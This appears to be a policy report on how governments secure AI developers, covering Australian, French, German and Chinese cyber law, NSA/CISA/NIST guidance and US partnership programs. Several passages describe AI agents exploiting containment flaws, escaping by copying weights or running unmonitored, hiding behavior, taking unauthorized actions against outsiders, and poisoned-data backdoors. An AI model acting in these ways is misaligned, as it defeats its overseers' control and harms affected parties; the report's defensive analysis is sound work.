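3. If an order would not be a practical and effective response, the minister can consider sending in ASD. This is possible only for a cyber security incident. The intervention must be reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible, and the prime minister and the defence minister must both agree to it.
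4. The minister gives the company a draft of the authorisation and 24 hours to respond, unless the delay would defeat the purpose.
5. The Secretary sends ASD a request identical to the one that the minister authorised. The authorisation lasts at most 20 days, but the minister can issue a new one when it expires.

ASD may do only what the request specifies, which can include installing software for analysis, changing how a computer works, disconnecting it from the network, removing it from the building, and copying, altering or deleting data. The Act makes no exception for an AI model's weights, which are data, so ASD could lawfully copy them if the authorisation specified it and the response required it. ASD must return any hardware it takes once it no longer needs it. The intervention provisions contain no similar rule for copied data, but the Act's general limits on using and disclosing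 protected information still apply.

ASD's staff can require the company to let them into its premises and give them information and help. If the company refuses entry, they may go in anyway, and a police officer may use reasonable force against property, though not against people. The minister may not authorise ASD to hack back at the attackers.

Afterwards ASD must report to ministers within three months, and the Secretary must report to a parliamentary committee. A company that objects has limited recourse. Lander & Rogers, a law firm, notes that Australia's main judicial review statute does not cover these powers. A company could still apply to the High Court, which has constitutional power to review ministers' decisions.

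Under the Act, the minister can also privately declare a critical asset to be a "system of national significance". The Secretary can then require its operator to install software that sends technical information, but not personal information, to ASD. Each notice lasts up to a year, and the Secretary can renew it. Because this power doesn't require an emergency, it may matter more in practice to a company with such a system than the power ministers reserve for serious emergencies.

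### Would the Australian power reach an AI company?

The Act names eleven critical sectors, and AI is not one of them. The nearest category is the "critical data storage or processing asset". To fall under it, a computer system must be used wholly or primarily to store or process "business critical data" for a government body or for the operator of another critical asset. The provider must also know that customers use it this way. Business critical data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people.

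A data centre in Sydney that mainly holds tax records or a major bank's customer files would probably qualify, as would a cluster that a developer sets aside to run its model for the tax office. A public chatbot running in the same building would probably not, because most of its users are neither government bodies nor operators of critical assets. A cluster that a developer uses only to train its own models also falls outside the category, because it provides no service to anyone else. The Act also excludes assets outside Australia, including the main computing clusters of the leading American developers.

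An AI company in Australia could still come under the power in other ways. A system it supplies to the defence department under contract can count as a critical defence industry asset. The minister can also privately declare an asset critical, so the public might never learn of it.

The broadest route applies even if the company's own system is not critical. Once an incident threatens a critical asset, the minister can authorise ASD to act on other assets that relate to any of the eleven sectors, which include commercial data processing. For example, intruders might take over an AI coding service hosted in Melbourne and use it to attack an electricity network, which is a critical asset. Ministers could then authorise ASD to act on the AI company's servers if the company could not or would not stop the attack and the other conditions were met.

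Australia may soon extend the Act explicitly to AI companies. Jill Slay, who led an independent review of the Act, found wide support for covering AI services and the largest cloud providers, according to iTnews' *Australia's critical infrastructure security laws "toothless"*. "Toothless" refers to the Act's everyday compliance duties, which many companies saw as optional or as a cost of doing business. The government accepted all six of Slay's recommendations in principle and is likely to expand the assets and sectors the Act covers in a second round of changes, according to Mondaq's *Security Of Critical Infrastructure*.

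The first round did little for AI. Stricter risk-management rules took effect on June 10, 2026 for assets such as electricity, gas and water, but data storage and processing stay under the older rules, according to a later Mondaq article. Home Affairs has also proposed a power to tell many critical operators at once to stop using a particular vendor's product. iTnews' *Gov proposes disclosure delay for most serious cyberattacks* reports that it currently has to tell each organisation separately. The new power would presumably let a minister shut a foreign AI model out of a whole sector.

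Australia's separate AI rules are at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the prime minister's department (PM&C) opened a consultation on AI training and large data centres with *Getting it right* (2026). The consultation also covers frontier model safety, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). A rapid government review has since made 18 recommendations, including that AI companies report security incidents and misaligned behaviour immediately, according to Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*. Despite that headline, Australia has not yet made these recommendations law.

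### France and Germany keep the jobs apart

France created ANSSI, its national agency for the security of information systems, by decree in July 2009, the year after a defence white paper called for a stronger agency against computer attacks. ANSSI answers to the prime minister through the secretariat for defence and national security, while the DGSE, the foreign intelligence service, belongs to the armed forces ministry. In a 2018 review of cyber defence, the French government contrasted this arrangement with the English-speaking countries' model. It argued that keeping cyber defence separate from intelligence protects civil liberties and makes companies more willing to accept the state's help.

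ANSSI has considerable legal powers, although it is not an intelligence agency. A law of December 2013 lets the prime minister set binding security rules for "operators of vital importance", which must report incidents to ANSSI and accept inspections. Under a defence law of August 2023, software publishers must tell ANSSI and their users about significant flaws in products supplied in France. If a publisher does not warn its users, ANSSI can order it to do so and can warn the public itself. The duty covers free products as well as paid ones, so a developer that offers an AI app in France probably counts as a publisher. When attackers threaten certain important systems, ANSSI can also place monitoring equipment at a hosting company, under the telecoms regulator's supervision.

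Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) grew out of the cipher office of the BND, the foreign intelligence service. By the end of the 1980s, the cipher office's work had spread from government codes to computer security in general, and a spy service was an awkward adviser for businesses and the public. Parliament made it a separate civilian office under the Interior Ministry, and the BSI opened in January 1991.

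The German separation is less complete than the French one. The Interior Ministry oversees the BSI as well as the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, which have an interest in breaking into suspects' devices. The BSI's statute lets it support the police and the intelligence services, including the BND, against threats involving information technology. The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to make the BSI more independent, which suggests that moving it out of the BND had not resolved concerns about its independence.

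A German law that took effect on December 6, 2025 overhauled the BSI's powers and implemented NIS2, the European Union's directive on network security. Cloud and data-centre providers above certain sizes must register, manage their risks and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. The BSI can inspect the most important companies, order them to fix defects and fine them. France was slower to implement the directive, and its Senate passed a bill to do so only in March 2025.

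NIS2 has no separate category for AI model developers, but it covers those that also count as, for example, cloud providers. Cloud providers generally answer to the country where they have their main European base. An American developer that runs its European business from Dublin would therefore deal mostly with Irish authorities, even if the BSI or ANSSI had concerns about its security.

The EU's AI Act comes closest among European rules to addressing the theft of model weights. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission enforces this requirement through its AI Office. ANSSI and the BSI can contribute expertise but do not enforce it.

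### China's two-day rule

China has no direct equivalent of either design. Its most relevant rule gives a civilian ministry early information about software flaws, and the intelligence services appear to receive it too.

China's regulations on security vulnerabilities in network products took effect on September 1, 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. It usually may not publish the details before a fix exists, and nobody may pass an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. The rules cover hardware and software and make no exception for AI. A Chinese developer that finds a way for outsiders to break into the software serving its model would have to tell the ministry, probably before it had fixed the flaw. It is less clear whether a prompt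 that merely tricks a model into misbehaving counts as a flaw under the rules.

The ministry takes early notice of software flaws seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in a vast number of programs, and reported it to the volunteers who maintained the tool. The ministry suspended a cyber-security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

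*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports with other government bodies. It found that those with access include the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. This is good evidence of access, but it does not prove that hackers used any particular report in an attack. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule was probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, but that inference rests mainly on timing.

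European law also requires companies to report flaws to the state, but only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies this duty to manufacturers from September 11, 2026, and requires a first warning within 24 hours. At least one attacker already knows about such a flaw, so the report is less useful to a spy. China also collects flaws that nobody has used yet. Its amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, added a general article on AI research and safety but no separate channel for reporting flaws in AI systems.

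### Shared knowledge against trust

The best argument for having one agency both spy and advise on protection is that spying on attackers reveals the threats they pose. In Canada, CSE is allowed to gather information from networks around the world to advise on protection, so an analyst who spots a planned attack doesn't have to persuade another agency to act on it. A small country such as New Zealand would also struggle to staff two expert bodies.

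Defenders in a separate agency can still receive intelligence. France runs a coordination centre where ANSSI works with the intelligence services and the military's cyber command during serious attacks. But each transfer of information takes time, which would matter most if thieves were already copying a model, and the service that owns the secret decides how much to share.

The main argument for separating protective work from spying concerns what companies will reveal. Canada's intelligence review body, NSIRA, acknowledged in its *Review of CSE's network-based solutions and related cybersecurity & information assurance activities* that CSE's protective work is often intrusive and affects important privacy interests. A company might accept such intrusion from a civilian agency but refuse it from one that also spies.

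Legislators in countries where one agency handles both intelligence and security have tried to build trust by other means. Canada requires the owner's written request before CSE enters a company's network. New Zealand limits how the GCSB may use information it obtains through protective work without an authorisation. The agency may use it only for that work and for threat reports, unless it gets a warrant for another use or the information is already public.

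In November 2024 Australia's Parliament limited what the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) may do with information it gets about a company's cyber incident, so that companies would be less afraid to call for help. The limits give companies real protection from regulators but much less from ASD's intelligence side, because one permitted purpose is "the performance of any of ASD's functions" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), and those functions include collecting foreign intelligence. Judging by its table of contents, the current law also restricts the use of volunteered information as evidence and shields ASD's staff from having to testify about it.

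There seems to be no good measure of whether companies tell a separate agency more than a combined one, and such a measure will be harder to obtain as more countries make reporting compulsory. China's case suggests that who else may receive a report matters more than which body receives it first. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is a civilian body, formally as separate from the intelligence services as the BSI is from the BND, but that does little for a company whose report reaches the Ministry of State Security anyway. On paper, a New Zealand developer that invites the GCSB in has firmer limits on the reuse of what it shares than a Chinese developer reporting to a civilian ministry. Those limits still depend on outsiders being able to check that the GCSB keeps to them.

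## Published security guidance and how it reaches developers

Most AI developers get only published advice from signals-intelligence agencies, usually a short document that anyone can download, and will never let these agencies into their networks. The advice is voluntary, but following it can become a duty later if a customer copies it into a contract, a standards body adopts it, or a court uses it to judge whether a company was careful enough.

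### How the agencies write it

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) does something during training or testing that nobody told it to do. The idea came from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to add AI to the government's existing advice on security incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

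NIST then held a workshop in May 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part. CAISI wrote the practices with the NSA's AI Security Center and CISA, drawing on its experience testing frontier models. A task group of NIST's AI consortium commented on the practices. NIST had planned that group for organizations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, so some of the companies the practices address probably helped shape them.

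Foreign agencies often "co-seal" a document, meaning they add their names to one that another agency led. Twenty-three agencies from 18 countries, including France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI, signed the first joint guidelines in 2023. A vendor that sells in all 18 countries gets one set of advice instead of 18, and an agency in a small country can offer its companies guidance it might not have had the staff to write.

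Joint guidance is vaguer because every signatory has to accept the wording. That is probably why the most pointed document so far, the September 2026 advisory on distillation attacks, came from three American agencies alone. They named the Chinese companies and, in many cases, the exact models each had copied from.

### What the agencies recommend

| Date | Subject | Lead agencies | Main audience |
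|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Secure AI development | UK NCSC and CISA | Companies building AI systems, often on someone else's model |
| April 2024 | Secure deployment | NSA | National security system owners and defense suppliers |
| May 2025 | Data security | NSA | Organizations that use AI or plan to |
| December 2025 | AI in industrial control | CISA and Australia's ASD | Critical infrastructure operators |
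| April 2026 | AI agents | ASD | Organizations that use agents |
| May 2026 | Model Context Protocol | NSA | Organizations that connect models to other software |
| September 2026 | Distillation attacks | NSA, CISA and FBI | US AI developers |
| October 2026 | Incidents in training and testing | CAISI, NSA and CISA | Organizations that train or test highly capable agents |

The 2023 guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. Most of the advice is ordinary software security applied to AI, such as identifying likely attacks before choosing a design and recording where each component came from. The guidelines matter now mainly because later documents build on them.

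The April 2024 sheet was the AI Security Center's first publication, and it dealt more directly with what a thief would want. IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024) highlights the advice to encrypt model weights, outputs and logs, and to keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. An intruder who copies the encrypted file then cannot use it. The protection is weaker while the model is running, because most systems have to decrypt the weights in memory to use them.

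In December 2025 the agencies issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. They warned that AI tools give attackers new ways into these systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. They advised operators to send plant data out to an AI system rather than give the system access to the controls, and to keep a way of running the plant without it. They also strongly advised against letting language models make safety decisions.

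The April 2026 guidance on agents groups the risks under privileges, design, behavior, structure and accountability (NSA, 2026). "Behavior" includes deception and goals that differ from what the user wanted, subjects a security agency would once have left to AI researchers. The NSA recommends introducing agents gradually, watching them closely and keeping a person responsible. An agent with more access than its job needs is especially dangerous because anyone who hijacks it gets all of that access.

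A month later the NSA published a sheet on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some of the weaknesses come from how the connected parts trust each other, so patching one part won't remove them.

Another joint document, on the AI supply chain, gives buyers terms to put in their contracts. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* lists a ban on training with the customer's data, a right to audit the vendor, and an "AI bill of materials", which is an inventory of a system's components.

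The October 2026 practices are the most specific to frontier development. A developer should assume that its agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the system meant to contain them. It should watch especially closely for agents escaping by copying model weights or by running a model where nobody is monitoring it. After an incident, the developer should replay the agent's actions against the strengthened controls to check that the controls would have caught them. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not teach the model to hide such behavior better. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes all ten practices.

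### Checking training data: a worked example

The May 2025 data guidance has ten steps, and those near the top cover where data comes from and whether anyone has altered it. *NSA Publishes Joint Guidance on AI System Data Security* (Smith, 2025) lists three areas of risk: the data supply chain, malicious changes, and drift, which is the gradual change in real-world data that makes a model less accurate without any attack.

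Image collections show the threat most clearly. Many public training sets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures for itself. Some of those addresses expire. An attacker can buy an expired one and put a different picture there, and everyone who downloads the set afterward gets the attacker's version. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of a well-known set of 400 million images, or 40,000 images.

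Under this control, the person who compiles the dataset computes a hash of each picture, a short string of characters that would be completely different if even one pixel changed. A developer that downloads the picture computes the hash again and discards the picture if the two hashes don't match.

An attacker who could alter both the data and the list of hashes would defeat this check, so the compiler signs the list. Making a digital signature requires a secret key, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The developer can then add its own signature to the version of the data it approves for internal use and set up its training system to reject any other. These signatures have to stay hard to forge, and the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* (December 2, 2026) urged industry to upgrade its cryptography quickly.

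The check stops the attack that uses expired addresses, but it also rejects pictures that websites have resized or compressed for innocent reasons, so the developer loses some good data.

The larger gap is that a matching hash proves only that the data hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. A picture or page that was already malicious will pass the check. Frontier developers are especially exposed because they collect much of their text themselves from the open web, where there is usually no trusted earlier hash to compare. They can hash the data as it arrives to detect later tampering by an intruder or an employee, but not by an employee who holds the signing key.

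A small amount of malicious text in a model's training data may be enough to do harm. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the researchers did not show that the result holds for much larger models or more dangerous behavior. Still, planting a few hundred documents is easier than planting enough to make up a fixed share of the training data.

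The supply-chain guidance also advises quarantining outside data and testing it before use. This helps against crude attacks, but testers will struggle to find a trigger phrase that only the attacker knows.

### From British advice to a European standard

Britain has done the most to turn this kind of advice into a formal standard. In January 2025 its technology department published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which it developed with the UK NCSC from the 2023 guidelines. The code has 13 principles. The department added the last one, on safely disposing of old data and models, after a public consultation.

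Under each principle, the department distinguished what a company "shall" do to comply from what it "should" do. For example, developers "shall" release hashes of the model components they share so that recipients can check them. The 2023 guidelines were suggestions, whereas an auditor can test whether a company has met a requirement worded this way.

The department then took the code to ETSI, a standards body based in France whose members include companies as well as governments. ETSI published it as a technical specification in April 2025, with the same 13 principles and about 70 detailed provisions. In January 2026, ETSI announced a full European Standard, EN 304 223, after national standards bodies had approved it. Buyers in any country can now cite the standard in their contracts.

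The standard is still voluntary. It is not one of the harmonized standards that give a company a presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act. It sets a baseline for all kinds of AI systems rather than a defense against a foreign intelligence service.

Britain has already turned part of one voluntary security code into law. In 2018 it published a code for internet-connected consumer products such as cameras and smart speakers. ETSI made that code into a standard, and Parliament passed a law in 2022. In April 2024, five and a half years after the code was published, three of its 13 guidelines became compulsory for products sold in Britain, including the ban on universal default passwords. The government has made no comparable commitment to legislate for the AI code, and a similar delay would be very long for a field that changes as quickly as AI.

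### How advice becomes a duty

In the United States, security guidance usually reaches developers fastest through government contracts. National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026) describes a rule that federal procurement officials proposed in June 2026 for contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information. It would require their systems to meet the latest revision of NIST's SP 800-171. NIST has no power to make companies follow that document, but a single sentence in a contract could require it. Purchases of off-the-shelf commercial products would be exempt, and these might include some AI subscriptions.

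U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Defense Secretary to draw up a framework of AI security practices and then change the department's procurement rules so that contractors must follow them. The strictest requirements, for the most capable models, should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

Section 1513 could be important for frontier developers because its definitions cover any AI system the department acquires and the components used to develop it, including the weights, training data and methods. A Pentagon contract might therefore require a developer to protect the original weights on its own servers, which the NSA cannot order it to do.

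The Pentagon does not appear to have issued the AI contract rules yet, and progress looks slow. Congress set no deadline for the framework and asked only for an update by June 16, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). Congress also told the Pentagon to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program for checking defense suppliers' security that took years to finish. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reports that at the end of August the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase, which was due to start on November 10, while a task force reviews the program.

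The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, has moved faster. Its clause for language models took effect on October 19, 2026. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that contractors must pass certain requirements down to subcontractors that handle government data, as defined in an appendix to NIST's voluntary AI framework. A contractor that builds on another company's model may be responsible for meeting the terms without controlling the model, and would then presumably ask the developer for the same promises.

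Legislators can also refer to accepted practice without restating it. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards and how they secure unreleased weights. The state can fine them for not following what they published. Each developer chooses its standards, so agency guidance becomes binding under this law only if a developer adopts it. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act asks signatories to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in secure hardware, which is close to what the NSA advised in April 2024.

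Guidance can also reach developers through the courts, though more slowly and with less certainty. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the company took reasonable care, and a published government recommendation is useful evidence of what a careful company would have done. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the October 2026 practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care and to influence contracts and insurers' questionnaires, even though the agencies stated that the document is not legal guidance. These lawyers advise companies on such risks, and they cite no judgment or insurance policy that has used the practices.

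They also point out that a developer following the advice will keep its agents' reasoning and rejected actions after an incident, and that a plaintiff's lawyers can ask for those records.

Some states explicitly reward companies for following published security guidance. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defense in certain data-breach lawsuits if their security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. Texas's AI law gives a defense to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. Both laws favor NIST's documents over the NSA's, which is one reason it matters that the two agencies now write some guidance together.

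### Does anyone follow it?

There is little evidence on whether the guidance has influenced developers. No agency seems to have published figures on how many AI developers have adopted any of these documents, and a download or a favorable comment from a company is weak evidence of adoption. Developers take many of the recommended measures, such as encrypting weights and restricting access to them, but they had their own reasons to do so before the NSA suggested it.

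The indirect evidence is discouraging. The UK NCSC blamed years of failure to implement "even basic cyber protections" for weaknesses that AI is now exposing, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, which cites the agency's latest annual report. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the Pentagon paused its certification program partly because suppliers were struggling to meet the existing standards. These requirements are older and better known than anything in the AI guidance. Most of these organizations are not AI developers, though, and a frontier AI company has far more money and security staff than a small parts supplier.

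Britain's voluntary code for connected products gives a rough idea of how quickly companies follow voluntary guidance. One of its main recommendations was that manufacturers give the public a way to report security flaws. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found that about 10% of the manufacturers it checked did this in 2018 and about 27% in 2022. The code may have helped, but most of the manufacturers checked still had not adopted this cheap and simple measure four years after the government recommended it.

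The amount of advice may be part of the difficulty. *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, collates more than 1,200 resources on AI safety, security and governance and warns that useful work gets lost among them. A large developer can pay people to read them, but a startup with two engineers will probably read at most one.

### Advice for users or for frontier developers?

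Critics commonly object that the guidance is generic and mostly for organizations that use AI, while the most valuable targets are the few companies that build the leading models. The documents published up to the spring of 2026 largely support this objection. The NSA (2024) wrote its deployment sheet for operators of systems that "an external entity" had designed and developed. Even the 2023 development guidelines were mainly for companies that build products on a model, whether they host it or access it over the internet.

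A frontier developer's security team can learn about encryption without the NSA, but it needs to know how a foreign intelligence service would get around that encryption. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that the real danger is the theft of unreleased models. The most detailed public work on this problem came from RAND, a think tank, which in 2024 described 38 ways to steal model weights and set out five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

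One reply is that AI users also need help, and they far outnumber developers. The NSA's official customers mostly buy AI rather than build it. Poor security at a hospital or power plant can cause a lot of harm even if the AI model it uses is perfectly secure.

The agencies can also cite their two most recent documents. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the distillation advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI, is addressed to American AI companies and describes what to look for, such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage. The October practices are mainly for those who train or test highly capable agents.

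Some critics now make the opposite complaint. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the October document neglects the outsiders whose systems the agents get into. He says four leading developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized actions by agents between July and October 2026, and that about half affected an outside party. His company sells security services to such outsiders, but he is right that the document's definitions are limited. The agencies do not count misbehavior caused by malicious instructions or a planted backdoor as a "control incident", so an attack through poisoned training data would mostly fall under other guidance.

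The objection is therefore weaker than it was a year ago, but neither new document is mainly about a state stealing model weights from a developer's own servers.

### The missing anti-theft guidance

In December 2025, Congress told the NSA in section 6601 to write guidance on protecting against theft and sabotage by hostile states. As of early December 2026, the NSA does not appear to have published anything it identifies as this guidance.

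The distillation advisory comes closest to the broad guidance the law describes, but it deals with copying through services open to customers. Congress also wanted advice on sabotage and the supply chain, so the advisory looks more like a response to a particular campaign.

The NSA may have finished the work without telling the public, since the law allows classified guidance. Keeping some of it secret makes sense, because a detailed account of how to protect a computing cluster from spies would also help the spies. But if all of it is secret, outsiders cannot judge whether it is better than the public advice.

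Representative Darin LaHood introduced a more ambitious bill in June 2025. Its "AI Security Playbook" would have had the NSA identify weak points in advanced data centers and at the leading developers, and work out which stolen items would do the most damage (congress.wiki, 2025). The NSA would also have had to consider when security needs might become so great that the government should be heavily involved, including a contingency plan for highly secure AI systems run by the government. Section 6601 has no such requirement.

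Eight months after section 6601 became law, the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that it had repeatedly heard of a gap in engaging top American AI firms about foreign spying. It directed the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to prepare a strategy for briefing those firms on the threats and hearing back from them.

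## Threat intelligence and direct help to AI companies

A published guide gives every reader the same advice, so it can't be used to warn one company that a foreign intelligence service is trying to get into its network this month. The Senate Intelligence Committee was worried about a gap in this kind of individual help. An agency can give such help only to a company that wants it, and the company usually has to reveal some of its weaknesses in return.

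### What a willing company can get

In a threat briefing, analysts tell a few of the company's staff which foreign groups are interested in it, how those groups work and what they have targeted elsewhere. If the material is classified, everyone present needs a clearance and the room must meet government standards. A briefing helps a security chief decide what to spend money on, but it rarely includes specific details that staff can use to block an attack at the firewall.

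Indicators of compromise, the technical traces an intruder leaves, are more immediately useful. Examples are the internet address of a server the intruder controls and the hash of a malicious file, and a company's systems can search for them automatically. But they go stale quickly, because an attacker can rent a new server in minutes. Patterns of behavior last longer. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the September 2026 advisory on distillation attacks told developers to look for accounts that run day and night without the pauses of a human user, and for sudden changes in an account's identifying details. Attackers can also read the advisory and program their accounts to pause, so the agencies have a reason to share their best indicators only through private channels.

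In a joint red-team exercise, agency and company staff attack the company's systems with its permission. They might try to reach the model weights through the network, or use prompts to make the model reveal data or ignore its limits. NSA staff can imitate a particular foreign service using secret knowledge of its methods, while a commercial testing firm relies largely on public reports and its own cases. The agency and the company must agree beforehand on who keeps the findings, because someone who stole them could use them to break into the company's systems.

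An agency can also advise on the security of a data center, including its guards, maintenance contractors and incoming hardware. The NSA has unusual expertise here. Since the Cold War, it has studied the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, which someone nearby can pick up and read. This problem is known by the code name TEMPEST.

Helping companies vet staff is the most sensitive service. The agency might check, for example, whether a job applicant has undisclosed ties to a foreign intelligence service.

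### What defense contractors already get

The NSA already offers some of this to military suppliers through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which opened in 2020. The center's services are free to companies that have a Defense Department contract or hold the department's nonpublic information. The department's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI should have made all four eligible.

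One service, protective DNS, checks each web address looked up on the company's network against a list of malicious sites and blocks connections to any that match. Another scans the company's internet-facing systems from the outside and identifies what the company should fix first. The center also shares unclassified threat intelligence, and since 2024 it has offered automated penetration tests, in which software tries to break in and reports how far it got.

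The published figures are mostly counts of activity. The NSA said that in a 2020 pilot with several contractors, protective DNS checked more than 4 billion lookups and blocked millions of connections to malicious sites. In 2025, NSA officials reported that automated tests at about 200 companies had found some 50,000 weaknesses and that the companies had fixed roughly 70% of them.

The repair rate is the better evidence because it measures something the companies did. Neither figure shows how many break-ins the services prevented, because the NSA has not published a comparison with similar contractors that did not use them. The results also may not apply to frontier developers, which can already buy address filtering and scanning from a dozen vendors and would gain mainly from intelligence that nobody sells.

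### The order to form partnerships

President Trump ordered a wider effort on June 5, 2026, in section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on AI in national security. He gave the Defense Secretary, the Energy Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center.

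The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting, better physical and digital security for data centers, and research that companies cannot do alone. Trump also allowed technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners". That could matter most to a developer with no military business, which could get a contractor's level of help without a contract. In the same memorandum, he told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI, which should eventually give the agencies more to share.

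He did not specify which companies' technology counts as most advanced, and he set aside no money. The agencies must coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable", so a developer could hear separately from the NSA, the Energy Department and others.

The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. No agency appears to have named a partner or published an agreement under section 4(c). The next day Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose job includes coordinating the government's dealings with AI firms. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had no visible part in it. The omission is odd because advising private companies on security is a large part of CISA's job.

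Some partnerships may be unannounced. A company that sells chatbots around the world has good commercial reasons not to advertise its work with the NSA, and the NSA would not want China to know which companies it was helping.

The government also has motives beyond security. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, treats the partnerships as leverage in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a two-part commentary with Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations. The government cannot build frontier models itself, so it offers developers contracts and security help, and can end the contracts as a last resort. The memorandum allows an exception of up to a year for threat-intelligence sharing when an agency would otherwise have to end a company's contracts. A developer could therefore keep getting warnings during a dispute, but only if the agency chose to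 ask for the exception.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Trump set up another channel three days before NSPM-11, in section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The section told the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily. The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14.

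AI models now find software flaws faster than people can repair them, and several companies may waste effort scanning the same program. According to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, an official told reporters that the clearinghouse would prevent such duplication and check that reported flaws were real, and that engineers from industry and government would then rank and fix them.

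*White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, a law firm's analysis published by Mondaq, describes three kinds of company that take part in Gold Eagle. AI developers, or others using their models, search software for flaws. The software's makers write patches, and operators of systems such as banks and power grids install them. If a model found a flaw in a program that many water utilities use, Gold Eagle would receive the report, check for duplicates and judge how urgent the flaw was. It could then pass the report to VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University where finders and software makers work out a fix before publishing the details. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that only the first stage is new. The Carnegie Mellon group behind VINCE has coordinated such disclosures since 1988.

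It is less clear who is in charge of Gold Eagle. It sits in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at the launch, the administration had not specified who would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. The clearinghouse also cannot order anyone to install a patch. The White House's launch statement (2026) credits the "Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department, but does not mention the NSA, so the NSA's current role is uncertain.

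The Carnegie Mellon institute that houses VINCE is a research center sponsored by the Defense Department, and such centers must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. K&L Gates warns that this may not match what companies expect when they submit something in confidence. The NSA, whose hackers could use an unrepaired flaw, is also part of the Defense Department.

Experts who spoke to Geller for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though they expected Gold Eagle to help organizations decide what to patch first. Their assessment of the design seems fair, since ranking vulnerabilities better does not supply the people to fix them. Volunteers maintain much open-source software and may lack the time to make the fixes.

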